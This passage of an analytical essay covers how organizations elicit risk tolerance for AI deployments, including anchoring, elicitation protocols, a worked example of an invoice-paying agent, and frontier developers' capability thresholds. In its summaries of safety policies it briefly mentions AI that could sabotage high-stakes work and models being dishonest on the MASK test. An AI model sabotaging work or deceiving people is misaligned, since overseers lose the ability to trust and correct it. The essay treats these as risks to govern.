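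SAS's software manual *The DTREE Procedure* includes another version, in which the company has a 75% chance of winning an amount and a 25% chance of losing the same amount. The largest acceptable amount is then about 1.10R, so directors who stop at $10 million in the even gamble should stop at about $11.4 million in this one. If they stop at $3 million, the form of the question has affected their answer.

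Once R is known, the company can calculate the certainty equivalent (CE) of any gamble, the sure amount it values equally. It sets the utility of the CE equal to the gamble's expected utility. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this gives:

CE = −R · ln[p₁ · exp(−x₁/R) + p₂ · exp(−x₂/R) + …]

Suppose the customer-service agent saves $1 million a year but has a 2% chance of a leak that costs $20 million. On average, the company gains $600,000 a year. The table shows how much the agent is worth to companies with different values of R, and the highest chance of a leak at which each would still use it.

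| R | Certainty equivalent | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | −$2.6 million | 0.4% |
| $10 million | −$0.2 million | 1.6% |
| $20 million | $0.3 million | 3.0% |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | 4.1% |
| No aversion to risk | $0.6 million | 5.0% |

A company with an R of $10 million should not use the agent without better safeguards. Analysts sometimes estimate the certainty equivalent by subtracting the variance divided by 2R from the average, but Smith presents this shortcut as an approximation for small gambles. Here the possible loss is twice R, so the shortcut would give a certainty equivalent of about +$0.2 million and lead to the wrong decision.

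Howard (1988) obtained R from the top executives of four large oil and chemicals companies. SAS reproduces the results, which ranged from $150 million to $2 billion. At each company, R was close to 6% of sales and one-sixth of shareholders' equity. The pattern is regular, but it comes from only four companies in related industries.

Other rules of thumb give very different answers. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) applied three of them to ExxonMobil's 2005 figures. One-sixth of the book value of its equity gave an R of $18.5 billion, one-fifth of its market value gave $70.4 billion, and a quarter of its exploration budget gave $0.24 billion. The budget rule was meant for exploration units, not whole companies, but even the other two results differ almost fourfold.

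Smith argues that large companies should have a much higher R than these rules usually suggest, because each shareholder bears only a small part of a loss. A shareholder with a personal R of $100,000 who owns one ten-thousandth of a company would want it to act as if its R were $1 billion. Managers may be more cautious because their own jobs are at stake. Bickel estimated that managers' incentives, the costs of financial distress and expensive outside funding do not fully explain the low values of R in the literature.

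Smith's argument applies to money that shareholders might lose. It doesn't show that a company should be bold with its customers' privacy, since a customer whose address leaks can't spread that harm across a portfolio. This is the main limitation of using gambles to set tolerances for AI. The gambles also have even odds, while many AI harms are rare, so the formula has to extrapolate from the directors' answer to situations they never considered. In the studies of individuals, behavioral tests of this sort were the least reliable measures.

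### Trade-offs between harm and benefit

A trade-off question asks directors to choose between realistic options:

> Agent A answers customers within a minute and has a 2% chance of a leak each year. With agent B, an employee checks every reply, so customers wait an hour, but the chance of a leak is 0.5% each year. Which would you choose?

The company then varies the figures. If the directors prefer A until its chance of a leak reaches 3%, they will accept an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk to save customers 59 minutes. From many such choices between options that differ in several ways, an analyst can estimate how much weight the directors give each feature. Market researchers call this *conjoint analysis*. *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences*, by an actuarial working party, considers it as a way to find out a company's attitude to risk, and warns that senior managers may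 need a great deal of work to reach a consensus.

Trade-off questions resemble the decisions that companies make, and they force people to consider the drawbacks of a restriction. But some directors will choose the safest option every time, whatever its drawbacks. They may sincerely refuse to trade privacy for speed, or they may just be answering the easy way, so the company has to ask which. Holzmeister and Stefan cite experiments in which adding or removing alternatives changed how much risk people took, which is another reason to include the option of using no agent at all.

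A tolerance from trade-offs also rises with the benefit, so this format suits routine errors better than severe harms.

### Numbers that influence the answer

Every format that uses numbers can anchor people in the strict sense. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65.

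Anchoring affects professionals too. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had real estate agents inspect a house and estimate its value. Agents who had seen a higher asking price gave higher estimates, though few named the price as a main consideration. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice before they suggested a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 suggested about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 about eight. Murphy and Matthews warn that people who assess AI risks may stay too close to the first probability they hear from a colleague.

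A tolerance is a preference, not an estimate, and the evidence that anchoring affects preferences is more mixed. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that students offered much more for goods such as wine after considering an arbitrary high price, but Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects in similar experiments. People who have never thought about an acceptable chance of a data leak may be easier to influence than people pricing wine, but these studies did not test that.

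Precautions take little effort, so they are worth taking anyway. If people need an example answer, it should be about an unrelated topic and use a different unit, such as how many minutes late a train may be.

The endpoints of a scale can also act as anchors. A slider from 0% to 10% makes 5% look moderate, while a slider from 0% to 1% doesn't allow that answer. Asking people to write a number in an empty box avoids this. If they find that too difficult, the company can offer widely spaced options, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, with room to answer outside that range.

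When the analyst raises or lowers the probability step by step, the starting point affects the answer. Directors who start at a 20% chance of a leak and work down may stop at 5%, while those who start at 0.01% and work up may stop at 0.5%. The company can start half the directors at each end. If the two groups stop far apart, the directors don't yet have a firm tolerance, and the company shouldn't record the average as if they did.

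### Matching the format to the decision

No format is best for every decision. The table suggests where to start.

| Decision | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms on a long list need a numerical limit | Verbal scale, or a matrix that the directors color themselves | Don't use the result as a limit |
| What customers or staff find unacceptable, and why | Ratings of a described scenario | Describe all harms equally plainly |
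| How much chance of a severe harm to accept | Loss limit that counts people affected | Ask about several sizes of harm |
| How much money the company may put at risk | Loss limit in dollars | Show the chance over one year and five |
| Whether to fund an AI project with uncertain profits | Choices between gambles | Leave out harms to other people |
| How much checking routine tasks need | Trade-offs | Include the option of not using AI |

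Asking in two formats and comparing the answers is worthwhile for an important decision. Suppose the directors set a limit of 5% on the yearly chance of a $20 million leak, and their choices between gambles imply an R of $10 million. With savings of $1 million a year, that R supports a limit of only 1.6%, before counting the harm to customers. A limit of 5% would suit a company with no aversion to risk. The directors may have misunderstood one of the questions, or they may feel differently about leaks than about other losses. Someone should show them both answers and ask which one they would change.

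## Running the session and turning answers into restrictions

Even a well-worded question can get a poor answer if the chair answers it first. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warns that in group discussions junior people may defer to senior ones, forceful ones may dominate, and the effort to agree can make everyone too confident. People who collect estimates from experts use step-by-step procedures, called *structured protocols*, to limit these problems. An organization can borrow many steps from these protocols when it asks about risk tolerance, but it can't copy a whole protocol because a tolerance is a preference, and no later event will show whether it was correct.

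### Protocols for collecting estimates

In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. They generally don't meet, so nobody can dominate, but they have little chance to debate.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings four to eight experts together with a trained facilitator. Each expert writes down an answer privately, and the facilitator then reveals the answers to the group. The experts discuss their reasons and agree on what a rational and impartial observer would conclude. In 2014, O'Hagan used SHELF with five experts to estimate how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. The group spent the morning on training, practice and reading the evidence, and began the estimate at 2:15 p.m.

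In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), experts study the problem alone and give a private estimate, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then give a second, anonymous estimate (Hemming, *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*). The organizers combine the second estimates without requiring the experts to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts IDEA for AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used it with nine cybersecurity experts, who gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. A single model of ransomware attacks required 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

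Researchers can check estimates against events. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 participants in eight groups predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and their predictions were later compared with what happened. Nobody can check a tolerance this way, which rules out some useful techniques. The Cooke protocol, for example, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but no such questions exist for directors' values. Averaging is also harder to justify. When two people estimate a risk, averaging may partly cancel their errors, but if one would tolerate a 1% risk and the other 5%, a limit of 3% may be one that neither thinks is right.

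Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, write that the functions analysts use to describe people's values are in many ways more "constructed" than "elicited". Directors who have never considered an acceptable chance of payment fraud will work out their view while they answer. What they read and hear beforehand may become part of that answer, so it is more important to control it.

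One variant of Delphi, the *Policy Delphi*, does deal with values. It brings out opposing views on a policy without settling them. *The Delphi method and health research* recommends it for planning health campaigns. The procedure below has a similar aim, but it has to end with a limit the organization can apply.

### The session in order

| Step | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
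| 1. Prepare | Directors read the same descriptions of harms and practise on an unrelated question | SHELF |
| 2. Answer alone | Directors write down limits for several harms, in varied order, with no incident named | Delphi, SHELF and IDEA for the privacy, experiments on anchoring for the order |
| 3. Work from both sides | For each harm, they name a clearly acceptable and a clearly unacceptable chance before choosing a limit | SHELF and IDEA |
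| 4. Cross-check | They answer again in a second format | Decision analysis |
| 5. Exchange reasons | The facilitator shows the answers without names, and directors discuss them | SHELF and IDEA |
| 6. Revise alone | They write down second answers | Delphi and IDEA |
| 7. Record | The company keeps both sets of answers and any disagreement | SHELF's forms |
| 8. Examine incidents | Assessors use incidents to estimate the risk | Added for tolerances |

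SHELF starts with an evidence dossier that all the experts review, so that they don't rely only on recent evidence or their own work. For a tolerance session, the dossier plainly describes each harm, how much loss the company could withstand, and what it would give up under each restriction. It leaves out incidents and risk estimates.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people give more weight to objectives that a list breaks down in more detail. If three lines of the dossier deal with fraud and one deals with late payments, fraud may seem more important for that reason alone. People also tend to give everything on a list similar weight. Asking directors to rank the harms first makes it harder for them to write 1% beside every one. Directors probably won't have the patience of the nine cybersecurity experts, so a list of five or six harms is enough.

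Early questions influence later answers, so their order matters. O'Hagan asked participants in his courses how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and how likely it was that more than 2 million were. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions, and the same pattern appeared in nearly all ten courses. If all the directors first read about a $100 million fraud, their later limits may shift in the same direction. Giving each director a different order keeps the effect from pushing everyone the same way, though it doesn't remove it.

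Directors will still remember incidents that the questions leave out, so after they have answered, the form can ask which recent events came to mind. The replies will help whoever compares these answers with later ones, though they won't correct any bias in the answers.

The company adapts SHELF's opening question so that directors approach a limit from both sides. In SHELF, experts first give a range outside which they would find the true value very surprising, and then a value in the middle. O'Hagan argues that the two ends of the range act as opposing anchors and should tend to cancel out. A director might write that a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss is clearly acceptable and a 10% chance clearly is not. SHELF's facilitator also challenges the range by asking experts to imagine that the true value falls just outside it. Here, the director would imagine that the estimate is 11%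 and the head of the project still wants to launch. A director who would be willing to discuss launching should raise the upper figure.

To narrow a range of 0.1% to 10%, the form can ask about 0.2%, then 5%, then 0.5%, then 2%, moving inward from alternate ends until the director can't say yes or no. The company shouldn't just take the middle of the range, because the ordinary average is about 5% but the geometric mean is 1%. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes software that works out a range from a series of choices in a similar way. In four experiments, it greatly reduced overconfidence in people's ranges compared with eight methods that asked for figures directly, although the participants were making estimates, not stating preferences.

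The second format comes before the discussion. If it came afterwards, both answers would reflect the same conversation, and their agreement would mean less.

During the discussion, the facilitator can ask what might justify a limit of 4%, so that whoever wrote it doesn't have to identify themselves. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument doesn't become twice as valid when two people make it. In a tolerance session, the facilitator also has to separate reasons for a limit from beliefs about the risk. "Our suppliers would go unpaid for months" is a reason for a low limit. The facilitator should pass beliefs about the risk, such as "The agent would never fall for that", on to the people who estimate it.

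The next step in SHELF is a group judgment, but asking for a second private answer seems better for a board, because directors can't choose their colleagues and may defer to some of them. The board still needs a single limit, which it can vote on in its usual way. SHELF records participants' names on one form and their arguments, unattributed, on another. A board can likewise keep the private answers anonymous and record only the final vote under the directors' names.

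### Bringing in the incidents

After the second answers are recorded, the assessors present their risk estimate and the incidents it is based on. They should have worked separately, and they can use IDEA without changes because they are making an estimate.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a bias, likely after bad news, in which people who want to be prudent raise their estimates of harm. Some risk assessors also deliberately use "conservative" figures at every step. If the directors then lower their limit to be safe, the caution is counted twice. The assessors should therefore give their honest best guess and a range, and leave the caution to the directors.

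*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, questions expert elicitation because it is expensive and few people understand both AI development and the fields in which AI could do harm. Some researchers use language models as substitute experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. A company could use a panel of models to find gaps in its own estimate, but it shouldn't use one to fill in the directors' tolerances, because a model's answer wouldn't show what those directors are willing to accept.

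Directors sometimes learn from an incident that a harm is worse than its description suggested. The company should then correct the description, ask them about that harm again, and keep the earlier answer beside the new one.

### Tests of debiasing

*Debiasing* means reducing systematic errors of judgment. Some errors are easy to correct; for example, people who neglect base rates do better when asked for the base rate separately. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class availability, anchoring and overconfidence as hard to correct, along with every bias that arises from what people want. They list many remedies that decision analysts use, but admit that few have been tested in controlled experiments.

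Some of these remedies did badly in later tests. Analysts often challenge an estimate with a hypothetical bet, or ask people to imagine how they could be wrong. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* reports two experiments with general knowledge questions in which both techniques did little to correct ranges that were too narrow. Automatically stretching the range and asking again worked better. Changing the question may therefore be more reliable than asking people to think harder about their answers.

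The finding most relevant to setting tolerances is more encouraging. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite experiments by Chapman and Johnson (1999) in which irrelevant starting numbers influenced people's judgments of value. Asking people to think of reasons that conflicted with the starting number weakened its influence. A facilitator can therefore ask each director for one reason to set the limit higher and one to set it lower.

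Evidence on training to reduce bias is mixed. *Debiasing Decisions* found that a single computer game or video produced lasting reductions in six biases. But *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that had measured such effects at least two weeks later, most of them on similar games and videos. Just one had tested whether the training carried over to a different, realistic setting. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

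Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested a training session of about 40 minutes on two groups. One was 71 professionals who contribute to a European country's national risk assessment, more than half of the total, and the other was 118 master's students. Afterwards, both groups showed less *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. However, everyone received the training, so practice with the questions may explain some of the improvement. The study measured the effect only on the same day and didn't test availability, the bias that matters most after an incident.

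The training included a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart, killing its crew. The case is a good way to teach people about evidence, but directors should do such training on a different day from the tolerance session so that they don't answer with a disaster fresh in their minds.

*Calibration* training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, suits the assessors better than the directors. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), one hour of training halved overconfidence in a forecasting tournament, and the effect lasted into the next year. But in another study, calibration training made underconfident intelligence analysts even less confident on some tasks. Assessors who are already too cautious after an incident might react the same way.

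Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments, only two of which involved groups. They excluded studies in which the best choice depended on people's risk preferences, because they needed a standard for judging whether decisions had improved, so their review doesn't show which methods help people state a tolerance. Even for estimates, O'Hagan says it isn't possible to say which protocol is most accurate, because a proper comparison would need a large number of experts.

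The case for the session therefore rests mostly on analogy. Collecting answers privately and varying the order take almost no extra effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify them, but a full day with a trained facilitator is harder to justify for a minor use of AI.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company is considering an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices without an employee's approval. The agent would save $0.5 million a year. The assessors estimate a 2% chance each year that fraudsters will trick it into losing $10 million.

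Before asking for any limits, the company lists several possible restrictions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that organizations often consider only one alternative to what they already do. Here the most promising restriction is a spending cap, which sends large payments to an employee. With the cap, the agent would save only $0.2 million a year, and the chance of a $10 million loss would fall to 0.5%. Some risk would remain because fraudsters could still take the money in many small payments. For simplicity, we assume that a ban would save nothing and carry no risk.

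Five directors state the highest yearly chance of a $10 million loss that they would accept.

| Director | Clearly acceptable | Clearly unacceptable | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| D | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| E | 1% | 10% | 4% | 3% |

During the discussion, someone points out that after such a loss the company would have to pay small suppliers late, and some of them might go out of business. This leads B to propose a lower limit, but E still thinks the company could manage. The board votes four to one for a limit of 1%, and the record includes E's objection. Without restrictions, the agent has a 2% chance of causing such a loss, which is over the limit. A spending cap reduces the chance to 0.5%, so the agent is given one.

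As a cross-check, the directors also chose between gambles. The largest even gamble they would accept for the company was to win about $19 million or lose half as much. This implies an R, the measure of willingness to take financial risks, of about $20 million. With the utility formula given earlier, the certainty equivalents in millions of dollars are:

- No cap: −20 · ln[0.98 · exp(−0.5/20) + 0.02 · exp(9.5/20)] ≈ 0.24
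- Cap: −20 · ln[0.995 · exp(−0.2/20) + 0.005 · exp(9.8/20)] ≈ 0.14

By this measure, the company should use the agent without a cap.

Suppose the company had skipped the session. Another firm's payment agent has just lost $10 million to fraudsters, and the chair asks, "Could we accept what happened to that firm?" Everyone says no, and the board bans the company's own agent.

| Question | Answer | Resulting restriction | Average yearly gain |
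|---|---|---|---|
| What chance of a $10 million loss would you accept? | At most 1% | Spending cap | $0.15 million |
| Which even gambles would you accept? | Up to winning $19 million or losing half as much | None | $0.30 million |
| Could we accept what happened to that other firm? | No | Ban | $0 |

The chair's question leaves out how likely the loss is, what the agent is worth and what else the company could do. By the same reasoning, a company with delivery vans would have to sell them after a news report of a fatal crash. A ban would also leave some risk of fraud, because employees who pay invoices by hand can be deceived too. But the question makes a ban look completely safe, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people give sure things extra weight when they choose between risks.

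The directors may still have said no because they believe the company couldn't survive losing $10 million. If they're right, the loss exceeds the company's risk capacity, and it may be reasonable to refuse even a small chance of it. But whether the company could survive the loss is a question for the finance department, which can answer it without mentioning the other firm.

### Finding out what changed

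Suppose the company did hold the session and the board decided to follow the gambles, so the company was using the agent without a cap. The board then hears about the other firm's loss and concludes that the company can't keep doing this. The table shows two changes, either of which would justify that conclusion, on the assumption that the cap always reduces the chance of a loss to a quarter.

| Situation | Chance of loss without cap | R | Certainty equivalent without cap | Certainty equivalent with cap |
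|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 2% | $20 million | $0.24 million | $0.14 million |
| Directors become more cautious | 2% | $5 million | −$0.10 million | $0.04 million |
| The estimate rises | 6% | $20 million | −$0.26 million | $0.01 million |
| Both change | 6% | $5 million | −$1.12 million | −$0.26 million |

Either change alone rules out the uncapped agent, but the capped agent is still worth slightly more than nothing. The calculation favors a ban only when both figures change. If a frightening story leads people to change both figures but the company has evidence for only one change, a ban is too strict.

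The company can repeat the questions and compare the answers with the record to see which figure has changed. The gambles are especially useful because their odds are fixed in the question, so news about payment fraud gives directors no reason to answer differently. If directors who had accepted a gamble to win $19 million or lose half as much now accept such gambles only up to about $5 million, their R has fallen from $20 million to about $5 million. Unless they can give a good reason, such as new debt, the company should treat the new answers as provisional and ask again later.

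If the directors answer the gambles as before but the assessors have raised their estimate from 2% to 6%, the reason should be in the assessors' notes. They might have written that the other firm's agent checked invoices with the same software. If the company's own agent rejects similar forged invoices in a test, the estimate should come down.

The two changes also require different responses under the board's 1% limit. If only R has fallen, the cap is enough, since the chance of a loss with the cap is still 0.5%. If the estimate has tripled, the chance with the cap is 1.5%, so the company has to add another safeguard or stop using the agent.

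### When two formats disagree

In the original session, the directors set a limit of 1%, while their R of $20 million implied that they should accept the agent without a cap at a chance of up to about 3.9%. Averaging the two would give a limit of about 2.5%. That would let the agent work without a cap, which four of the five directors had just voted against.

It is better to show the directors what the cap costs. It gives up $300,000 of savings a year to lower the annual chance of a $10 million loss by 1.5 percentage points, a reduction worth $150,000 a year on average. The cap is like an insurance policy that costs twice what it pays out on average. People buy such policies, so directors who want the cap aren't necessarily making a mistake, but they should be able to say what they are paying for.

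Judging by the record, B and others were thinking of suppliers who might go out of business, while the gambles covered only the company's own money. The two formats measured different things, so the directors can keep the 1% limit and write down that it protects suppliers.

If the record had contained no such reason, the directors might have misjudged the probabilities. O'Hagan asked people on a course how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport. Their average answer was about 90 minutes whether he first asked for a time they were 95% sure or "almost sure" would be enough. Directors may likewise write 1% when they only mean "very unlikely". The facilitator can ask them to picture 100 companies like theirs and say whether they would accept one such loss a year across those companies, and then whether they would accept four.

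The directors might instead have been too willing to risk imaginary money. The gambles favor the cap only if R is below about $7.6 million, so one check is to ask whether they would accept an even chance of winning $7.3 million or losing half as much. If they hesitate, the case for using the agent without a cap is weak.

If the disagreement remains, the board can use the cap while it considers the matter further. On average, this costs the company $150,000 a year compared with having no cap, and the cap is easy to remove. The written restriction should include the figures behind it:

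> Employees approve all large payments. The board adopted this rule because the estimated yearly chance of a $10 million loss without it is 2%, and our limit is 1%. We set the limit at 1% mainly to protect small suppliers. One director would have accepted 3%.

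## What frontier AI developers' thresholds say about their tolerance

*Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, face the same task as the company with the invoice agent, but the possible harms are much larger and most would fall on the public. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would regard severe risks as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could choose what form their thresholds took. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes *risk thresholds*, which state a probability and severity of harm, from *capability thresholds*, which describe an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards. The companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds.

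A capability threshold is useful to an organization worried about its reaction to the news, because the developer writes it down before the model exists. But the threshold only specifies when the developer will act, so readers have to infer how much risk the developer will accept afterwards.

### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can describe a plausible way it could lead to such harm, tests can measure it, existing tools do not already allow the same outcome, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion failed these criteria, so OpenAI moved it to other policies. Choosing which capabilities to track is already a decision about tolerance,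 and OpenAI makes it before anyone has tested a model.

OpenAI then describes the ability that could lead to the harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The words "meaningful" and "novice" largely determine how much risk the threshold allows. A company more worried about biological or chemical attacks might act as soon as a model saved a trained biologist a few weeks.

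Automated tests have a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Experts can follow up with closer studies, including laboratory work, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence as a whole. Setting the score low leads to safeguards for models that don't need them, but a high score lets some dangerous models through. This seemingly technical choice depends on the company's tolerance for risk, meaning how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more dangerous model.

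OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High threshold. It accepts the risk that remains, but describes the size of that risk only with the word "sufficiently".

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose people make a certain number of serious attempts to build a biological weapon each year, free use of the model would raise each attempt's chance of success, and safeguards prevent most attackers from using it. The expected number of extra attacks per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the added chance of success and by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards.

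| Attempts per year | Added chance of success per attempt | Attackers stopped by safeguards | Extra successful attacks expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 percentage point | None | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1 percentage point | 99% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 1 percentage point | 99.9% | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 1 percentage point | 99% | 0.05 |

The capability threshold is the same in every row, but the accepted risk differs by a factor of up to 1,000.

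### What the developers have written down

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's framework is at version 2, from April 2025. The two are similar in form but differ in some important details.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Help with chemical or biological weapons, automated research, and AI that could sabotage high-stakes work | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
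| How severe the harm is | Described in words, or by comparison with COVID-19 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| How likely it may be | Attackers must not become "significantly more likely" to succeed | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
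| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board |

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can keep track of the dangers. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly helps to double the rate of progress. Doubling means making what would have been two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly improvement would become 81-fold. A superhuman AI researcher would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, as would several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

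Comparing the two companies' tolerances requires looking at both their thresholds and their responses, because a low threshold with a mild response may permit as much risk as a high threshold with a strict one. Anthropic has the lower threshold, a doubling, at which it plans measures such as keeping logs of all critical development work. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, but does not promise to do so if other developers don't. OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher, but its rule there is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

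Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset some people. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had reserved the right to do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

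The companies give little justification for the levels they chose. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get enough attention, but that reason would also fit a bar of hundreds of deaths or tens of thousands. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published similar frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, and requires a company governance body to approve the safety argument before release. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes, then assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk,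 Meta stops development. A leadership team makes the decision.

In August 2025 xAI set numerical limits under the heading of risk acceptance. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits on test behavior are precise enough for anyone to check, but they don't limit the chance of harm. If a model answers one restricted question in 20 at random, someone who asks in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

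### Two thresholds reached in 2026

OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The 2025 framework had left the safeguards for this level blank. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave two reasons for concern: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the early evidence about Astra.

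OpenAI had to decide how much protection was enough when a valuable product was nearly finished and an incident had just occurred. Both conditions can distort a stated tolerance, the product by encouraging the company to accept more risk and the incident by encouraging it to accept less. Still, the evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own model and was a good reason to act regardless of what had happened at Hugging Face. The threshold was useful because it required OpenAI to make the decision, but it would have been more useful if the company had written down in 2025 how much risk it would accept from a model like Astra.

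In a securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under Anthropic's policy, expected progress counts toward the threshold as well as observed progress.

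METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the early warning threshold. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, had access to private data. The two differed over whether the models had the ability in question, and the disagreement does not seem to have been about tolerance. In February, Anthropic (2026) had said that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective judgments than it would like.

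Capability thresholds are probably easier to check than risk, but these cases suggest that the advantage is smaller for broad abilities, such as speeding up research, than for narrow ones that a laboratory can test.

### Letting a risk threshold set the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how an AI system could cause harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mostly relies on from day to day. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

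For example, using the earlier figures, suppose a company would accept at most 0.0001 extra successful biological attacks a year, or about a 0.01% chance. With 50 attempts a year and safeguards that stop 99% of attackers, the model could add at most 0.02 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, because 50 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A threshold of one percentage point would be 50 times too high. Alternatively, the company could keep that threshold and require safeguards that stop 99.98% of attackers.

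Koessler and colleagues list several benefits of a stated limit on harm. It makes it harder for a company to decide, after building a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates, helps it divide safety work sensibly between different dangers, and leaves it free to replace a safeguard with a better one. A limit on harm also corresponds more closely to what the public cares about than a test score does.

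Koessler and colleagues take seriously the main objection to risk thresholds, that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. We have little experience of the worst harms, and the same general-purpose system may help a terrorist, a vaccine researcher and a student. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

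This seems right as an argument against an automatic rule. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 500 a year, the acceptable increase in each attempt's chance of success ranges from 0.2 to 0.002 percentage points. A company can't base its release process on a figure that might be wrong by a factor of 100.

But the objection is weaker than it seems, because the company could tell that its rules were too loose without knowing the true number of attempts. Even with only five attempts a year, a one-point threshold and 99% effective safeguards would allow 0.0005 extra attacks, five times the limit. The company also can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate. Choosing a capability threshold and a set of safeguards already relies on some view of how attempts turn into harm, and others can't criticize that view if it is left unwritten.

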